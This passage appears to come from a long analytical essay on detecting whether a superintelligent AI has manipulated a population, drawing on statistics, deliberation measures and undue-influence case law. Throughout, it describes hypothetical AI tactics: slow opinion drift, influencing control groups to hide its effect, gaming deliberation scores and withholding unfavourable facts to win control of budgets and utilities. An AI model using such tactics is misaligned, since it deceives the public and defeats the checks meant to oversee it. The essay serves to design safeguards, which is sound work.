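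The size of the groups depends on how small an effect the checker needs to detect. Suppose she asks a yes-or-no question on which opinion is split about evenly. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the groups do not differ, and wants an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting a real difference of size D. The number of people she needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / D² = 3.92 / D²

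where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For a difference of one percentage point, D is 0.01 and n is 39,200. In separate laboratory experiments, Shi and colleagues calculated that they needed only 64 people per condition, but they were looking for an effect of half a standard deviation. One point near 50% is a fiftieth of a standard deviation. An effect 25 times smaller requires 625 times as many people.

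A patient AI could move opinion by only 0.2 points a year and still raise support for handing over the budget from 45% to 55% in fifty years. The table shows how many people a checker would need in each group to detect this drift at different times.

| Years of drift | Difference between the groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 points | 980,000 |
| 5 | 1 point | 39,200 |
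| 20 | 4 points | 2,450 |
| 50 | 10 points | 392 |

In a country of ten million, detecting the drift in its first year would require keeping about a tenth of the population away from the AI. A group of 2,450 would be much easier to arrange, but the drift would probably not be detectable until around the twentieth year, when the vote might already be over.

The table assumes that people's opinions are independent, which is unlikely if whole towns go without the AI together, because neighbours read the same newspaper and have the same mayor. With 1,000 people in each town and a correlation of just 0.01 between neighbours' opinions, the checker would need about eleven times as many people, or about 430,000 per group, to detect a one-point difference. Surveying the same people before and after would reduce the number needed, but the more their answers vary at random, the smaller the reduction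 would be.

### Contamination and the ethics of isolation

An unexposed group in the same country would not stay unexposed for long. Its members would have relatives who talked to the AI, read newspapers written with its help, and live under laws passed on its advice. Kanwal and Tran note that people's preferences develop together through shared surroundings, so one cannot treat each person's changes separately.

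Contamination of the unexposed group makes the AI's effect look smaller than it is. If that group picks up 80% of the influence second-hand, a true effect of one point appears as a difference of 0.2 points, and the checker needs 980,000 people per group to detect it instead of 39,200. If the group picks up all of the influence, the two groups will not differ, no matter how much the country's preferences have changed. An AI that knew about the comparison could deliberately cause this by influencing the unexposed group through relatives and the press, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

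Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised trial in which some people gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections. They followed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. This shows that a checker can learn something by removing a technology from people who already use it. But the participants' friends were still on Facebook, and the trial measured the effect of stopping, which may differ from that of never having started. The trial also could not show that Facebook had manipulated anyone, since people who left it also had more free time, which could have caused the changes.

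The same would be true of an unexposed group. Its members would go without the AI's honest advice and its well-run hospitals as well as any manipulation, so if they trusted the AI less than other people did, they might have had less reason to trust it. A third group could help, made up of people who used a simpler assistant that gave them the same facts and whose workings the checkers understood. A difference between that group and users of the superintelligent AI could not be due to the facts alone. It might still come from better explanations, but the checkers would have fewer harmless causes to consider.

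Keeping people away from the AI also raises a serious moral objection. If its doctors save lives, some members of the unexposed group will die for the sake of the comparison. Researchers often stop a medical trial early when the treatment clearly works, because they can no longer justify withholding it. Adults might consent to living without the AI, but their children could not.

People in the unexposed group would need the right to leave, and their leaving would bias the comparison. In an unexposed town of 1,000 adults, half might favour giving the AI control of the budget. If 200 of those supporters moved away to be near an AI hospital, support among the remaining 800 would fall to 37.5% without anyone changing their mind. A checker comparing them with an exposed town where support was still 50% would wrongly conclude that the AI had raised it by 12.5 points. Religious communities that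 avoid such technology might volunteer, but their views on authority probably differed from everyone else's before the AI existed.

A less drastic arrangement would restrict only what the AI may discuss. People in the unexposed group could still get medical care and help with tax returns from the AI, but it would not talk to them about politics or its own powers. They would lose far less this way. However, the AI could still win their trust through good medical care, and could then use that trust when the restriction ended.

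### Estimating the baseline when everyone is exposed

If everyone already uses the AI, the checker has to estimate the baseline from other evidence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested one method on recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts that people see. They trained a model on past records of what users saw and chose, then used it to predict how users' preferences would change under a different recommender. For the baseline, they used a recommender that picks items at random, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

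They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They scored each recommender by how well its choices suited users' current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. The true score was 3.36 for a recommender that pursued only engagement and 15.52 for one penalised for shifting preferences. The learned model estimated these scores at 7.17 and 15.15, so it ranked the two correctly but gave the worse one more than twice its true score. A checker who relied on such a model might notice a problem but badly underestimate it.

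Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real users would be more complicated, and that the method requires a good account of how preferences lead to choices. The method also assumes that the past is a guide to how the new system will affect people, but history from before a superintelligent AI would contain nothing like one. Random selection is a reasonable baseline for recommending videos, but random advice would not be a reasonable baseline for an AI that advises a minister on the budget.

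Checkers could instead forecast the baseline from surveys taken before the AI arrived, but long forecasts are very uncertain. Suppose opinion on questions like this used to shift by about 5 points in a typical decade, with no tendency to return to its earlier level. Over twenty years it would shift by about 7 points, and a forecast with a 95% range would have to allow for 14 points either way. The AI could move opinion by 10 points without taking it outside that range. Surveying more people would not help, because the uncertainty comes from how opinion changes over time rather than from sampling error.

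The agreement could also require the AI to vary its behaviour at random. Each year, for example, it might have to avoid discussing its own powers in half of the country's districts, which the checkers would draw by lot. Nobody would lose access to a hospital, so the groups could contain millions of people, and the checkers could use ordinary election results as well as surveys. They would have to confirm that the AI had kept quiet, and conversations across district borders would hide part of the effect. A difference between the districts would show that the AI's remarks that year had changed votes. If the checkers found no difference, they could conclude little about the previous nineteen years, because people in both sets of districts would have come to trust the AI over that period.

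## The view that good deliberation is evidence of independent judgment

If nobody can estimate what voters would have believed without the AI, a checker could look instead at how well they reason now. Deliberative quality is how well a person or group weighs reasons, evidence and opposing views before deciding. If the voters who gave the AI control of the budget can explain why, answer their critics and change their minds when they hear a better argument, their judgment would seem to be their own. A checker could use the measures of deliberative quality that political scientists have developed for parliaments and citizens' assemblies, though most weren't designed with AI in mind.

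This view rests on a common idea of autonomy, that people govern themselves when they act on reasons they have weighed. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that structured public deliberation plausibly preserves autonomy because it changes people's minds mainly by helping them recognise reasons they endorse. Some theorists think deliberation is also what makes a vote legitimate. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) quotes Bernard Manin's view that legitimacy comes from how people's will is formed ("the process of its formation"), not from a will they already had.

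Discussion might also expose manipulation. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) draws on research suggesting that people reason badly alone but much better in groups, where they have to convince others and others can point out their mistakes. People might therefore abandon a conviction that the AI had planted once they had to debate it. The AI turned Piet against self-government partly by reminding him of his bad year as a football club's treasurer. In a discussion, he would have to defend his view to people who had run other clubs well. The checker also would not need twenty years of transcripts or an unexposed group, and would not have to decide who ought to set the budget.

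### Scoring speeches

The best-known measure is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) bases it on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of fair argument. Coders take each speech that demands a decision and score it in seven categories.

Suppose Piet speaks at a public meeting before the vote. He says the AI should set the budget because it can monitor every ministry's spending at once and so catch waste early, and because it faces no elections and so can plan decades ahead. He says the whole country would gain. He calls his opponents' worries about accountability serious and proposes that parliament keep a veto for five years.

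| Category | Possible scores | Piet |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 if an interruption disrupts the speech, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 for no reason, 1 for a reason with no clear link to the demand, 2 for one complete justification, 3 for two or more | 3 |
| Content of justification | 0 for group interests, 1 for neither group interests nor the common good, 2 for the common good | 2 |
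| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0 for only negative remarks, 1 for no explicit remarks, 2 for at least one positive remark | 1 |
| Respect for others' demands | Same as above | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 for ignoring them, 1 for disparaging them, 2 for a neutral mention, 3 for valuing them | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 for holding one's position, 1 for a compromise that belongs in another debate, 2 for one that fits this debate | 2 |

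Piet does better than many politicians. Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a February 1998 House of Commons debate about women's issues, which contained 56 relevant speeches. No speaker attempted a compromise, so all 56 speeches scored 0 for constructive politics. Two coders working separately agreed on 461 of 504 judgments (91.5%), but on only 73% of the judgments about the level of justification.

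Agreement between coders shows that they are applying the same rules, but not that the rules capture good deliberation, as Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Conclusion and research outlook*. Bächtiger and Lindell also note that researchers have not established what score counts as high or low.

The more serious gap for a checker is that the index ignores sincerity. Habermas also required speakers to be sincere, but Steenbergen and colleagues deliberately left this out because coders cannot observe a speaker's true preferences. Even a perfect test of sincerity would not help with Piet, because he believes every word of his speech.

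### Scoring the fit between reasons and preferences

Niemeyer and colleagues wanted to measure how deliberation affects a group's thinking, as well as how politely people talk. Their Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) uses a survey that participants fill in privately before and after deliberating. Participants sort roughly 20 to 40 statements about the issue by how much they agree with them, then rank a handful of policies. Researchers call the statements considerations and the policy rankings preferences.

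For every pair of people, the researchers calculate how similar the two are on considerations and how similar they are on preferences. They use correlations, which run from −1 for opposite answers to 1 for identical ones. If two people agree about the considerations to some degree, they should agree about the policies to about the same degree. The index penalises any gap. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula as

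DRI = 1 − (2 / N) × Σ |r_C − r_P|

where N is the number of pairs, r_C is a pair's correlation on considerations, r_P is its correlation on preferences, and the sum runs over all pairs. A group with no gaps scores 1, and a group with an average gap of 0.5 scores 0. People can disagree sharply and still score well, provided their disagreements about policy match their disagreements about the reasons.

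In Far North Queensland, a citizens' jury of 12 people considered what to do with a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. Their DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49 after deliberation. From the start, they had largely agreed on the considerations but not on what to do with the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims from both environmental and development interests. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied. In Uppsala, Sweden, it rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only completed the surveys.

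A small example shows what the index can and cannot detect. Piet and another voter, Lotte, each rank five considerations and four ways of setting the budget. (With rankings, the correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank.) At first, Lotte's order of considerations is the same as Piet's except that she swaps the top two and the bottom two. S is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. On the budget options, their ranks differ by 1, 1, 2 and 0, so S is 6 and the correlation is 0.4. There is only one pair, so

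DRI = 1 − 2 × |0.8 − 0.4| = 0.2

The AI then spends four years steering both of them towards the same view. They now put competence first among the considerations and AI control first among the options, and rank everything else identically too. Both correlations are 1, and

DRI = 1 − 2 × |1 − 1| = 1

Piet and Lotte get a perfect score. They would get the same score if they had reached their shared view through four years of hospital board meetings, as Hanna did, because the calculation uses only their answers. The DRI therefore measures whether people's reasons and preferences fit together, regardless of who supplied the reasons.

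Niemeyer and colleagues recognise that the score would rise if people conformed on both considerations and preferences, or unconsciously adopted an expert's framework. They reply that people answer in private, so they gain nothing socially by conforming, and that participants who continued to disagree also became more consistent. They add that an expert's framework would have to be improbably comprehensive and persuasive to win over a diverse group. This is a good reply when human experts spend a few days with a jury, but a much weaker one when a superintelligent AI has spent twenty years with everyone.

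Statistical tests offer a little more protection. *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a software package for calculating the index, includes a test of whether the links between considerations and preferences could be due to chance. One way to run such a test is to shuffle the policy rankings among the participants and see whether the score falls. If all the participants think alike, shuffling changes nothing, so the checker would learn that the perfect score meant little. But an AI could defeat this test by steering people into two opposing camps, each with its own matching reasons and preferences. Shuffling would then lower the score, and the original result would look like genuine reasoning.

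The choice of survey statements also matters. Researchers usually collect them from long interviews and the media. Flechtner developed a method that saves much of this work by having a language model draft them from large numbers of news articles. But if the superintelligent AI had kept some consideration out of the news, such as its own forecasting errors, the survey might omit it too, and people could score highly without having thought about it.

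### Polling people before and after they deliberate

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups, and let them question experts with opposing views. Then they poll the same people again. Fishkin and colleagues measure how far opinions move and how much participants learn.

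America in One Room, a 2019 poll with 523 participants, covered subjects including tax and benefit reform. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed results from this poll and three later ones, and found that deliberation had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

They then used the polls to judge AI's influence. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six AI models from 2025, either about policies from the polls or, as a control, about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Across the 65 proposals, their average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls, while the travel conversations showed no such pattern. But the AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

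This is mild evidence that the models mostly informed people. Hewitt and colleagues accept that an AI could produce the same shifts by different means, and that a model might sometimes inform people better than a poll does. They also advise against training AIs to match the polls. An AI trained that way could reproduce the results on 65 familiar proposals and still steer people's views on the budget.

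A deliberative poll about the budget itself would be more useful to a checker, as a group version of the disclosure experiment suggested earlier. If support for the AI fell from 55% to 35% once people had heard both sides, the earlier support had probably depended on what they had not been told. But the result is only as reliable as the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that no expert can compile those from a neutral standpoint. If the AI compiled them, the poll would mostly measure the effect of another selection of information by the AI.

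### When an AI takes part in the discussion

AI can already produce discussions that score well. Flechtner gave groups of five AI agents topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. Across 1,320 discussions, the agents averaged 2.94 out of 4 on an automated version of the DQI, compared with 2.98 for people at a European deliberative poll. The agents were polite and gave reasons, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. Even when their instructions stated the norms of good deliberation, their DRI rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in human assemblies.

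A DQI score is therefore easy to fake, at least for an AI that writes or coaches the speeches. The DRI was harder for these models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. But newer models have since overtaken them, and a superintelligent AI could presumably work out which answers would be consistent, then lead people to give those answers.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants prepare for a group discussion by talking to an AI that prompts them to reflect, others reflect without an AI, and a control group does no structured reflection. An automated DQI measures the quality of the discussions. If the AI improves the scores, a slanted version that asked searching questions about only one side might improve them just as much.

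*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes that people supply the ideas, exchange the arguments and reach the conclusions, while AI helps to collect views, prompt reflection, structure the exchange and summarise the results. These limits are sensible for an AI that people trust. But a manipulative AI could still influence the outcome by choosing whose argument to summarise first or which views to treat as alternatives, even if people did all the visible reasoning.

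The "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for divided groups to agree on, raises a related problem. In tests that *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and fairer. Flechtner objects that such ratings cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the system just found wording that everyone could accept. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also reports a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, an assembly run by an AI will contain too many people who already trust AI.

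### True evidence, carefully selected

All three measures have trouble with an AI that gives people facts and sound arguments but leaves out whatever might change their minds. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) calls this "rational manipulation" and gives the example of Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make him doubt her position. She thinks he would be wrong to doubt it, so she deliberately doesn't mention them, and he has no good reason to expect her to hold anything back.

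Anna sincerely believes what she is arguing for, and an AI that sincerely believed it would run the budget better than ministers could likewise choose which evidence voters see. Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob even if she is right about abortion, because he never agreed to let her decide which evidence he could handle. In a short conversation, she could reasonably say that she only had time for her most important points, but an AI that had talked to someone every day for twenty years could not.

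Thinking more carefully can often help people resist flattery or a catchy jingle but, as Breakey points out, it does not help against rational manipulation, which works through careful thinking. The more faithfully voters follow the evidence the AI has given them, the more reliably they will reach the conclusion it is steering them toward, and the better they will score for deliberation.

One reply is that people can look for evidence elsewhere. Breakey answers that Bob doesn't know there is anything to look for. A group has a better chance, though, because one member may happen to know what the others have missed.

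Take the earlier voter who became 86% confident in the AI after hearing the ten facts in its favour and none of the ten against it. Suppose each person in a group of 12 has a 5% chance of having learned any given unfavourable fact from another source. The chance that at least one of them knows it is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46

On average, the group will know between four and five of the ten missing facts. If members share them, their confidence should fall to about 73%. If each person has a 20% chance of knowing each fact, the group will typically recover nine of the ten, and its confidence should fall to about 53%, close to the 50% that all twenty facts would justify. If the chance is 1%, the group will recover only about one and remain about 83% confident.

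Deliberation can therefore correct a biased selection of facts if people have enough independent sources. The calculation assumes that their sources are independent, that whoever knows an unfavourable fact mentions it, and that the others believe her. These assumptions become less likely to hold as the AI supplies more of the news and people trust it more. A checker should therefore find out where participants get their information before drawing any conclusion from how well they argue.

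### A harder test

A sealed deliberation would help by keeping the AI out of the discussion. People would meet for several days without access to the AI, with human moderators and coders, and the AI would not know in advance who was taking part or what they would discuss. It could not coach the speakers or adjust its arguments when the discussion turned against it. But the participants would still be affected by the AI's influence on them over the previous twenty years.

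The organisers should therefore also supply evidence selected by someone other than the AI. They could use original hospital accounts, reports from foreign auditors and testimony from people in towns where the AI's planning had failed. They could also ask one team to make the best case against giving the AI the budget. Finding such evidence could be difficult if the AI keeps the accounts. It would be easier if the agreement had required humans to keep separate records from the start.

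Several groups should deliberate separately, each briefed by a different team, so that one forceful speaker or biased briefing cannot decide the result. Even then, they could all reach the same conclusion because the AI had influenced them beforehand. How far each group changes its view after hearing outside evidence is more useful to observe than whether the groups agree.

Invented figures can illustrate the possible gain in diagnostic value. Suppose support for the AI would fall by at least 15 points in 40% of such groups if the country had been manipulated, and in 10% if it had not. The diagnostic value would then be 4. A checker who starts with a 10% estimate of manipulation and sees support fall that far in one group should raise her estimate to about 31%. If support fell that far in all of three independent groups, she should go from 10% to about 88%. If it did so in none of them, she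 should go down to about 3%. Real groups from the same country would not be fully independent, so their results should move her less.

### What low scores could reveal

The measures may be better at detecting crude manipulation. A voter who gave in to the AI's nagging may have no reason for her choice, and would then score 0 for justification. One who gave in to a guilt trip might rank AI control first even though most of her considerations point the other way, which would tend to lower her group's DRI. In Queensland, misleading campaigns had left a similar mismatch between what people thought about the rainforest and what they wanted to do with the road. If sealed deliberation raised the DRI sharply, something had probably been interfering with people's reasoning beforehand.

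Factors other than an AI can also cause a low score. Niemeyer and colleagues found that groups improved less on complex issues unless they first spent time building trust and agreeing how to deliberate. The British MPs of 1998 made no compromises, and no AI was involved. A checker would need scores from before the AI was introduced, on issues of similar difficulty, to know whether a low score was unusual.

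She could also measure how much people's views differ before they deliberate. Flechtner calculated the average distance between participants' survey answers, which was about 18.8 in human groups and 6.5 in groups of AI agents. Deliberation reduced the human figure only to 17.6. If the citizens' starting figure fell from 18.8 to 10 during twenty years with the AI, ordinary discussion probably wouldn't explain the drop. Their views might have converged because the AI had taught them all the same true things, or because it had steered them all the same way. The checker could try to tell which had happened by giving a sealed group outside evidence and seeing whether the old disagreements came back.

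## The view that manipulation can be inferred from the relationship, as courts do

Judges have dealt with a version of the checker's problem for more than two centuries. Suppose an elderly man gives his house to his nurse, and his children suspect that she talked him into it. Nobody else was in the room, and if the man is still alive, he may say he is glad he did it. Under the doctrine of undue influence, English courts can set aside gifts, contracts and wills obtained by improper influence. Since they rarely see the influence itself, they ask who trusted whom, who gained, and whether ordinary motives can explain the gain. A checker who did the same would not have to score anyone's reasoning or trace the history of anyone's values.

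### Actual and presumed influence

The modern rules come from *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. A claimant can prove actual undue influence by showing that someone put improper pressure on her, such as unlawful threats. This usually requires direct evidence of what that person did.

A claimant can also rely on presumed undue influence. She has to prove that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained some ascendancy over her. She also has to prove that the transaction calls for explanation, because people in that relationship would not normally make it. The other party then has to produce evidence that she acted freely. If he can't, the court infers that he abused his influence.

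Courts presume conclusively that one party had influence over the other in some relationships, including doctor and patient, solicitor and client, and parent and child. They don't presume that the stronger party misused it, so a patient, for example, must still point to a transaction that calls for explanation. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, thought it would be absurd to presume undue influence behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent. But the more a transaction harms the weaker party, the more convincing the explanation must be.

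Lord Nicholls illustrated the method with a case from 1881, in which an impoverished father got his children to pledge their future inheritance as security for his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but the children won because they were still under their father's control and knew little about business, and the father did not come to court to explain himself.

### Miss Allcard and the Sisters of the Poor

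The best-known case on presumed influence is *Allcard v Skinner*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1887. As Allen (2022) recounts, a London priest named Nihill introduced the 26-year-old Miss Allcard to an Anglican sisterhood, the Sisters of the Poor, in 1868. Her wealthy father died the same year. She formally joined the sisterhood in 1870, and over the next few years gave its superior, Miss Skinner, money and railway stock. Miss Allcard later sued for £10,171, very roughly £1.3 million at 2020 prices.

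By the time she made the largest gifts, Miss Allcard had taken a vow of poverty and promised obedience. The sisterhood's rules required her to treat her superior's voice as the voice of God and forbade her to seek outside advice without Miss Skinner's consent. She said more than once that she wanted to leave, and Miss Skinner told her she was bound for life. Miss Allcard left anyway in 1879 and became a Roman Catholic. She asked for her money back in 1885.

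The first judge, Kekewich, ruled against her. He thought she had understood the rules when she joined, and had been able to discuss them with her brother, a barrister. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the evidence showed that she was unusually intelligent.

The Court of Appeal considered only two gifts of railway stock from 1874. Its judges thought Kekewich had paid too much attention to her state of mind when she joined, and looked instead at her situation when she made the gifts. By the same reasoning, a free and informed decision to accept an AI's advice in the first year would not show that people were still accepting it freely in the twentieth.

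The appeal judges found that nobody had deceived Miss Allcard or put any pressure on her beyond the vows and rules. According to *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence* (Ridge, 2003), they were adamant that Miss Skinner and Nihill had behaved with complete propriety, and neither had profited personally. The judges still presumed undue influence because Miss Allcard had submitted so completely to her superior. Miss Skinner could not rebut the presumption, since the sisterhood's own rules had kept Miss Allcard from getting independent advice. Miss Allcard would probably have ignored such advice anyway, and Kekewich thought she would have taken it for a temptation of the devil.

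Miss Allcard still lost, by two judges to one, because she had waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood to make her claim. Lord Selborne had explained in *The Lindsay Petroleum Company v Hurd and Others* (1874) that delay can defeat such a claim if the claimant has behaved as if she had given it up, or has left the other side in a position where granting it would be unfair. The Spectator reported that her first Catholic director had dissuaded her from reclaiming the money, so she had evidently thought about it. Lindley, one of the majority judges, reasoned that she had in effect confirmed the gifts by considering the matter after she left and choosing to let them stand. The sisterhood had also spent most of the money on charity, with her approval. Cotton, who dissented, would have let her recover part of the money.

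In *Evans v Lloyd* (2013), as reported by Law Journals, a judge upheld a man's gifts but explained what would have followed if the recipients had held undue influence over him. His failure to object while the relationship lasted would not have protected the gifts, and the court would have measured any delay from his death. By the same reasoning, living contentedly under an AI's influence for twenty years would not amount to consent.

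### Evidence of manipulation, or a protective rule?

The judges had just cleared Miss Skinner of misconduct, so it isn't obvious what they were presuming about her. Lord Nicholls treated the presumption as a way to infer a fact, that the stronger party abused his influence, when direct evidence is missing. Cotton, in 1887, thought instead that courts could intervene on grounds of public policy to prevent the abuse of such relationships, even if the recipient of the gift had done nothing wrong.

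The difference matters to someone checking a non-manipulation term because, on Lord Nicholls's account, a successful claim is evidence that the AI manipulated people, while on Cotton's it shows only that the circumstances were too risky for the transfer to stand. The parties could adopt Cotton's version for undoing transfers and require better evidence before punishing the AI for a breach. The presumption would then be less likely to get an honest AI punished, though the AI might still lose what people had given it.

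The doctrine can also protect people who never complain. Ridge describes the Australian case of *Quek v Beggs*, in which a terminally ill woman gave most of her property to her Baptist pastor. She was estranged from her children and relied almost entirely on the pastor and his wife. On a generous reading of the facts, the pastor sincerely shared her belief that God wanted him to have the property. Mrs Quek never changed her mind, but after she died her children sued, and the court set the gifts aside.

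The court set aside the woman's gifts even though she was content with them, and it did not have to work out which of the pastor's remarks had moved her. Those are large advantages over most other ways of checking for manipulation. But someone with an interest in the property had to bring the case. If everyone in a country had come to trust its AI, there might be nobody with a reason to sue, as disappointed children have, so the agreement would need to give some outsider the right to do so.

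### Independent advice in *Etridge*

The *Etridge* decision dealt with eight appeals involving wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for the debts of their husbands or their husbands' companies. In most of the cases, the bank tried to take possession of the home, and the wife said that her husband had pressured or misled her. A bank would not normally know what had happened between husband and wife, yet it stood to benefit from it.

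The judges decided that whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the bank has to take precautions if it wants to rely on her signature. It must write to her directly, explain why it wants her to see a solicitor, and ask her to choose one. It must send the solicitor the relevant financial information, along with any facts that make it suspect she has been misled. It should not go ahead until the solicitor confirms in writing that he has advised her.

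The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband. He must explain in plain language what the documents mean, including that she could lose her home, and how serious the risks are. He must tell her that the decision is hers alone and check that she wants to proceed. If he thinks the guarantee is a bad idea, he should say so, but he can't normally veto it. He should refuse to act further only if she is obviously being grievously wronged.

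Lord Nicholls rejected a proposal that would have come much closer to verification by requiring solicitors to satisfy themselves that the wife was free of undue influence. He thought the questioning would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive, and that solicitors were not equipped for it. The bank's precautions are meant to reduce the risk of undue influence, and are not expected to reveal whether it has occurred. Lord Bingham, another of the judges, thought they should virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but would only reduce the risk that he had coerced her.

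A person can understand a gift and still make it under someone's influence, so courts decide case by case whether advice freed the giver from that influence. Allen finds that judges disagree about advice the giver ignores. Some think sound independent advice can still rebut the presumption, while others think this is almost impossible unless the giver follows it. The stricter view seems safer against a skilled manipulator, who could let people consult anyone once he was sure they would not listen. But it also comes close to giving the adviser a veto, which Lord Nicholls refused to do.

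### From one bad night to years of dependence

American courts have paid more attention to tactics. In June 1964 police in California arrested a schoolteacher, Donald Odorizzi, on charges of homosexual activity. By his account, he had gone forty hours without sleep when the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. They told him they had his best interests at heart and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. They said the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest if he did not resign at once. He resigned. The next month a court dismissed the charges, and in September the district refused to take him back.

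The California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966) allowed his claim of undue influence to go ahead, without deciding whether his account was true. The judges described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment" and listed seven common signs of it:

- The discussion takes place at an unusual or inappropriate time.
- The parties complete the deal in an unusual place.
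- The stronger side insists on finishing at once.
- It puts extreme emphasis on the bad consequences of delay.
- Several people work on one person.
- The weaker party has no outside advisers.
- The stronger side says there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser.

No single sign is enough, but several together may show excessive pressure. The judges were careful not to let everyone who regrets a purchase undo it, so a woman who buys an unfashionable dress from a persuasive saleswoman has to keep it.

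The judges thought ordinary pressure on a weak person and extraordinary pressure on a normal person were equally unfair. A healthy, well-rested adult could therefore be a victim if the other side was strong enough, which makes this reasoning especially relevant to a superintelligent AI. But most of the seven signs describe a hurried encounter. A patient AI could avoid those signs by spending ten years preparing people, raising the subject on a weekday afternoon, and encouraging them to take all the time they needed.

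California's statutory test is better suited to slow influence. Section 15610.70 of the state's Welfare and Institutions Code, in force since 2014, defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and leads to an unfair result. Courts must consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority and tactics, and the fairness of the result. Vulnerability includes illness, dependence and isolation, and the tactics include controlling someone's access to information. To judge fairness, a court can ask whether the result departs from what the victim previously intended, but an unfair result alone does not prove undue influence.

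### Wills

Ashfords' *A first look at the recommendations in the Law Commission report 2025* explains that English courts do not presume undue influence when someone challenges a will. If a man gives his carer a house while he is alive and his family challenges the gift, the court may presume undue influence. But if he leaves her the house in his will, his family has to prove that she coerced him. In May 2025 the Law Commission, an independent body that advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, recommended letting courts infer undue influence over a will where the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it.

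The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) gives reasons why undue influence is hard to prove, and they apply closely to manipulation by an AI. Undue influence often happens behind closed doors, the influencer is usually someone close to the victim, and the victim is dead by the time of the trial. The evidence is often circumstantial, so a court is likely to conclude that the persuasion was legitimate. People whom an AI had manipulated would still be alive to testify, but they might sincerely deny that they had been manipulated.

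The Law Commission recommends putting the burden of proof on the alleged influencer because that person is "best placed to speak to their own role" in the making of the will, according to Hull & Hull's *Law Commission Recommends Reversing the Onus of Proof for Undue Influence* (2025). An AI with complete records of its conversations would be far better placed to do this than most suspected carers. Ashfords notes that the ultimate test of undue influence would stay the same, and a challenger would still need enough evidence to raise suspicion. According to Macfarlanes' *Modernising wills*, the government called the report important and timely but did not immediately promise to carry it out.

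### A town gives away its water system

Imagine a town of 30,000 people that has taken advice from a superintelligent AI for ten years. The AI forecasts demand for water, finds leaks, drafts the council's papers and answers residents' questions. Leakage has fallen from 25% of the supply to 10%. The council now votes to give the AI permanent control of the reservoir, the treatment plant, the pumps and the price of water. A charter clause that predates the AI requires the waterworks to stay in public hands, so the council repeals it the same evening. Hardly anyone objects. A regional inspector, who can bring such cases under the agreement, asks a court to set the transfer aside.

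The inspector can easily show that the town trusted the AI. She also needs to show that the transfer calls for explanation. The fall in leakage explains why the council would want the AI to run the pumps, and a five-year contract that the town could cancel might need no further explanation. But the fall in leakage does not explain why the council gave up the power to take the pumps back. California's factors also support her case, except perhaps the one on tactics, since she may have no evidence of improper ones.

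| Factor | Odorizzi's account | The town |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Exhausted and distressed after an arrest | Healthy residents who depend on the AI for advice |
| Apparent authority | His superiors, who said they wanted to help him | An expert adviser with a ten-year record |
| Tactics | Haste, threats and no time for a lawyer | No haste, but the AI prepared most of what councillors read |
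| Fairness of the result | He lost his job over charges that a court soon dismissed | Good service, but a permanent loss of control and a break with the old charter |

The burden now passes to the AI, which has to show that the councillors understood what they were doing and decided independently of its influence. It could show that they understood by producing its briefing papers, if these disclosed its own mistakes and included the arguments against the transfer. Independence is harder to show, but the AI might point to engineers from another region who questioned the councillors in private, or to earlier votes in which they rejected its proposals. It might also argue that the transfer had to be permanent because a new reservoir takes thirty years to pay for itself. The court could reply that a thirty-year lease would have been enough.

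Invented figures show what the shift in burden adds. Suppose the inspector starts with a 10% estimate that the AI has manipulated the town. She thinks 30% of manipulated towns would make a transfer like this within ten years, and 5% of unmanipulated ones. The transfer itself should raise her estimate to 40%:

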